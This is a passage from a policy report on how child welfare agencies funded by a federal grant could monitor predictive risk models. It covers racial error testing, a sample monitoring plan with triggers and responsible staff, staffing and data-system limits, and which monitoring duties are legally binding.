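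A grantee should therefore ask the bureau for a written answer before it finishes its plan. The ban applies to the grant money, so an agency might also pay for the comparison from its own budget and keep the accounts separate. Once an analyst has matched scores with outcomes, breaking the results down by race takes little extra work.

Correcting a racial gap could be riskier for a grantee than measuring one, because the bureau might treat separate thresholds by race, like those Oregon set, as discrimination.

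States still need to run the test if they leave race out of the model. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* advises states to exclude race and geography as variables and to test the model's performance across demographic groups. The FAQ is an unsigned handout on the website of the legislature in North Carolina, one of the grantee states.

### Four questions the notice leaves partly open

Chor and colleagues divide the work of building and running a model into seven steps, from choosing the decision it should inform to maintaining it after launch. The last step covers most of what a monitoring plan needs.

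| Question | Chor and colleagues | The funding notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures? | Those used to choose the model, plus shifts in the data, staff decisions and children's later outcomes | The agency's choice |
| Who monitors? | A named person or unit, with technical support | Staffing and governance in general |
| Who answers for errors? | The agency, under a set procedure for correcting them and helping the children affected | Not covered |
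| What triggers retraining? | A marked change in the measures | Not covered, though the agency must explain how it will review the weights |

Their first answer means an agency should keep monitoring with the measure it used to choose the model, and not switch to AUC after launch because AUC is easier to calculate.

Chor and colleagues apply the framework to a program that supports foster placements at risk of breaking down. Each month, the model lists the 100 children at highest risk, and caseworkers decide whom to refer. The agency then tracks the number of referrals, the spread of scores, the racial makeup of the children referred and how long their placements last. It also asks caseworkers whether they feel pressure to refer too many children or too few.

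One warning sign in this example could mislead an agency. Chor and colleagues suggest that less stable placements among referred children than among children who were not referred be treated as a possible error. But the program is meant for the children at highest risk, so their placements may well break down more often even if the model and the program both work. The agency should instead compare referred and non-referred children with similar predicted risks.

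The framework also leaves the agency to decide how large a "marked change" is. If the agency doesn't set a number, managers can respond to a bad quarter by waiting for another one.

### A sample plan

The plan below is for an agency that receives 1,000 referrals a month and uses a model to help decide which to screen in. The model predicts removal within two years and flags about 240 referrals a month as high risk.

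| Measure | Frequency | Trigger | Action | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs:** blanks and zeros in each field, and the scores of fixed test cases | Weekly | A test score changes, or a field passes its preset limit | Repair the fault, and suspend the scores if it could change recommendations | Data manager |
| **Calibration:** observed and expected removals within six months, by score band | Monthly | A CUSUM alarm | Look for changes in policy or screening, then recalibrate or refit if needed | Lead analyst |
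| **Group errors:** positive predictive value, recall and false positive rate by race | Yearly | A group's result is worse than at launch by more than the margin of error | Check that group's inputs and removal rates, then correct the model or suspend it | Quality assurance director |
| **Overrides:** share of recommendations to investigate that staff reject | Monthly, and yearly by race | The rate moves 10 points from its usual level, or the racial gap changes by 5 points in a year | Review the disputed cases and ask staff for their reasons | Hotline manager |
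| **Outcomes:** random reviews of 25 low-score, screened-out referrals, and hospital injuries by score | Monthly reviews, yearly injury comparison | Reviewers find a child in danger, or injury rates stop rising with the score | Reopen the child's case that day, and refit or withdraw the model if its scores no longer identify children at risk | Deputy director |

The agency should set the CUSUM's limit from its own number of cases, as in the hospital methods, and adjust the other triggers the same way. With 240 flagged referrals a month and a usual override rate of 39 percent, chance alone would move the monthly rate by ten points about once in 50 years. An agency with 60 flagged referrals a month would see a change that large by chance about once every nine months, so it should use a wider limit or combine several months.

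Measuring errors for each group requires the longest periods of data. If the model flags ten children in a group each month and 40 percent of them have the outcome, a year of data gives a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points for the positive predictive value. The agency would need three years of data to reduce it to about five. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation probably handles far fewer cases than Texas, so it may need several years of data even for its overall results.

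During the grant, agencies will mostly have to measure each group's errors using removals within six months. They should compare these errors with six-month results from the records used to test the model, because positive predictive value will always look worse over six months than over two years.

The table also has to work when something goes wrong. Suppose the agency moves to a new case management system in March 2028. In the first week, only 18 percent of 250 families have an earlier case in the model's inputs, compared with the usual 30 percent. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance. The data manager enters an invented family with a known history, finds that the model is reading an empty database table, and suspends the scores. After the repair, the agency rescores the week's referrals and finds 15 that should have had a high-risk flag, including six that staff had screened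 out.

Fixing the table won't change the decisions already made about those six families, so the plan should also have a supervisor reread their cases first and send an investigator wherever the new information changes the decision. The agency should also look for families whose scores were too high, since some may be under investigation because of the fault. Chor and colleagues recommend reporting such errors and the agency's response.

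The person who built the model should not be the only one who decides whether a trigger has been met, especially in a state that builds its own models. Nebraska plans to develop and maintain its models without an outside vendor, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). This avoids the secrecy that hampered Illinois, but the analysts who know the model best will also have the most reason to defend it. Someone outside that team needs the authority to turn off the scores the day a trigger is met, and hotline staff need to know how to work without scores.

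When they announced their awards, neither Nebraska nor Indiana named a measure it would track. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) promises "governance structures and quality assurance processes", a phrase that also appears in ACF's announcement.

### Whether agencies have the staff and data

ACF's March brief argues that the models use information already in case management systems and take far less effort than assessments staff fill in by hand. The FAQ on the North Carolina site estimates that a state with accessible data can often go from an idea to a pilot within a year, without a major technology overhaul.

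Those savings come from using a model, and monitoring takes additional work. The think tank FREOPP supports wider use but asks for more than the federal notice does, including regular bias assessments, periodic validation, independent review and public reporting. It also concedes that technology cannot make up for inadequate staffing, poor training or weak supervision. However, its account of the evidence is inconsistent. The web version of its paper credits Allegheny County with a 23 percent reduction in deaths and near-deaths, while the PDF, FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), credits Los Angeles County. The figure probably comes from Los Angeles, where pilot offices had a difference of that size.

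Critics doubt that agencies have enough staff for predictive tools, since the field has a workforce crisis. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, said in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* that such a tool can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking". Others worry about bias and surveillance. StateScoop reported in December 2025 that many agencies feared their data were not clean enough for a model.

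ACF's own findings on state computer systems support some of these doubts. Since 2016, federal rules have encouraged states to replace their old child welfare databases with a Comprehensive Child Welfare Information System (CCWIS), which should make records easier to share and check. Adams, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Child Welfare Technology System Implementation Shows Minimal Progress*, found that only 10 percent of the 41 new systems were fully operational, and that projects still in development had been under way for nearly eight years on average. The lead author, Alex Adams, runs ACF and is the main federal advocate of predictive models.

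The 10 percent figure somewhat understates progress, because some states already use new systems that do not count as fully operational while a few modules are unfinished. But two of the grantees seem to be at an early stage. Nebraska had no active project, and Oklahoma had claimed $40,000 for its new system, the least of any state that had claimed money, though claims can lag behind the work.

An agency with an old database can still use a risk model. Los Angeles has used one since 2021, and California has claimed $539 million for maintaining its older systems. Idaho was the first state to complete a new system, which took just over three years, and it then added a statewide model. A new system does not guarantee better data, since the effectiveness of such systems "has not yet been established", according to Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Modernizing child welfare data systems to improve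 transparency and accountability*.

Switching data systems while the model is running poses a greater danger for monitoring. Allegheny lost most of its behavioral health variables when its source systems changed their categories, and a new statewide database could change hundreds of fields at once. A grantee that expects to switch systems before September 2029 should either launch the model after the switch or run both databases side by side for a few months and compare the scores they produce.

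Adams and colleagues also list the staffing problems that have delayed these projects, including too few people with the right skills, no overall data strategy, and poor coordination between child welfare managers and IT staff. An agency with those problems would struggle with the sample plan too. The input checks can run automatically once they are written, but a person has to investigate each alert, and checking calibration and group errors requires an analyst who can match scores with outcomes.

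The grant will not pay for many such people, because its roughly $200,000 a year also has to cover developing the model, training staff, evaluating the project and sending two people to meetings in Washington. Adams told StateScoop that any state can get federal money for half of its qualifying costs without waiting for another grant. The share can be much lower for work that falls outside the federal foster care program or does not meet CCWIS requirements. Adams and colleagues put the average for such work at 17 percent. For an analyst who costs $100,000 a year, the state would therefore pay $50,000 or about $83,000, depending on how ACF classifies the job. The administration's 2027 budget calls for wider use of predictive analytics but gives no expected costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare Funding in the President's FY2027 Budget*.

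An agency that cannot afford the whole plan could start with a simpler model or a single office. It should not show scores to staff while putting off the monitoring. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) argues that agencies should not use a model for high-stakes decisions if it is poorly calibrated, drifts over time or performs inconsistently across groups. Mathematica sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in setting a high standard, but the standard is reasonable. An agency cannot know whether its model meets that standard without monitoring it.

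### Which duties are binding

The ten grantees must monitor their models as a condition of their funding. The terms of each award incorporate the funding notice, and an agency accepts those terms when it draws down funds. ACF can require corrective action if a grantee does not comply. But the notice is so general that an agency could probably comply by monitoring only the measures on which its model does well.

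The condition does not apply to the agencies that already use models, because Allegheny, Northampton, Los Angeles, the Colorado counties, New York City and Idaho are not among the grantees. It also does not apply to a state that starts using a model next year with ordinary federal matching funds.

Federal regulations require states that build a CCWIS to have a data quality plan. This plan could support the first row of the table, because it should help an agency find blank or inconsistent fields. It would not show whether a predicted risk of 40 percent is still accurate, or whether errors have grown for one racial group.

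The Children's Bureau has also issued guidance that encourages agencies to consider predictive analytics when they modernize their systems, according to Mathematica. Such guidance is usually not binding. The federal page for ACF's June 2026 memo on system modernization, *Clarifying Duplication in Modular Modernization, Replacement, and Data Readiness Efforts* (2026), carries a disclaimer that such documents lack the force of law unless a law authorizes them or a contract incorporates them. The funding notice cites an executive order on trustworthy AI, but the order's title indicates that it concerns AI in the federal government.

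State and local AI laws can add duties that vary by place, so each agency needs legal advice on its own model. A law that mentions algorithms may not require testing them. New York City's reporting law, for example, has not led the city to publish an error rate for its child welfare model. A state could require agencies to publish the outcome counts missing from New York's disclosures and to name the official who must act when the numbers get worse.
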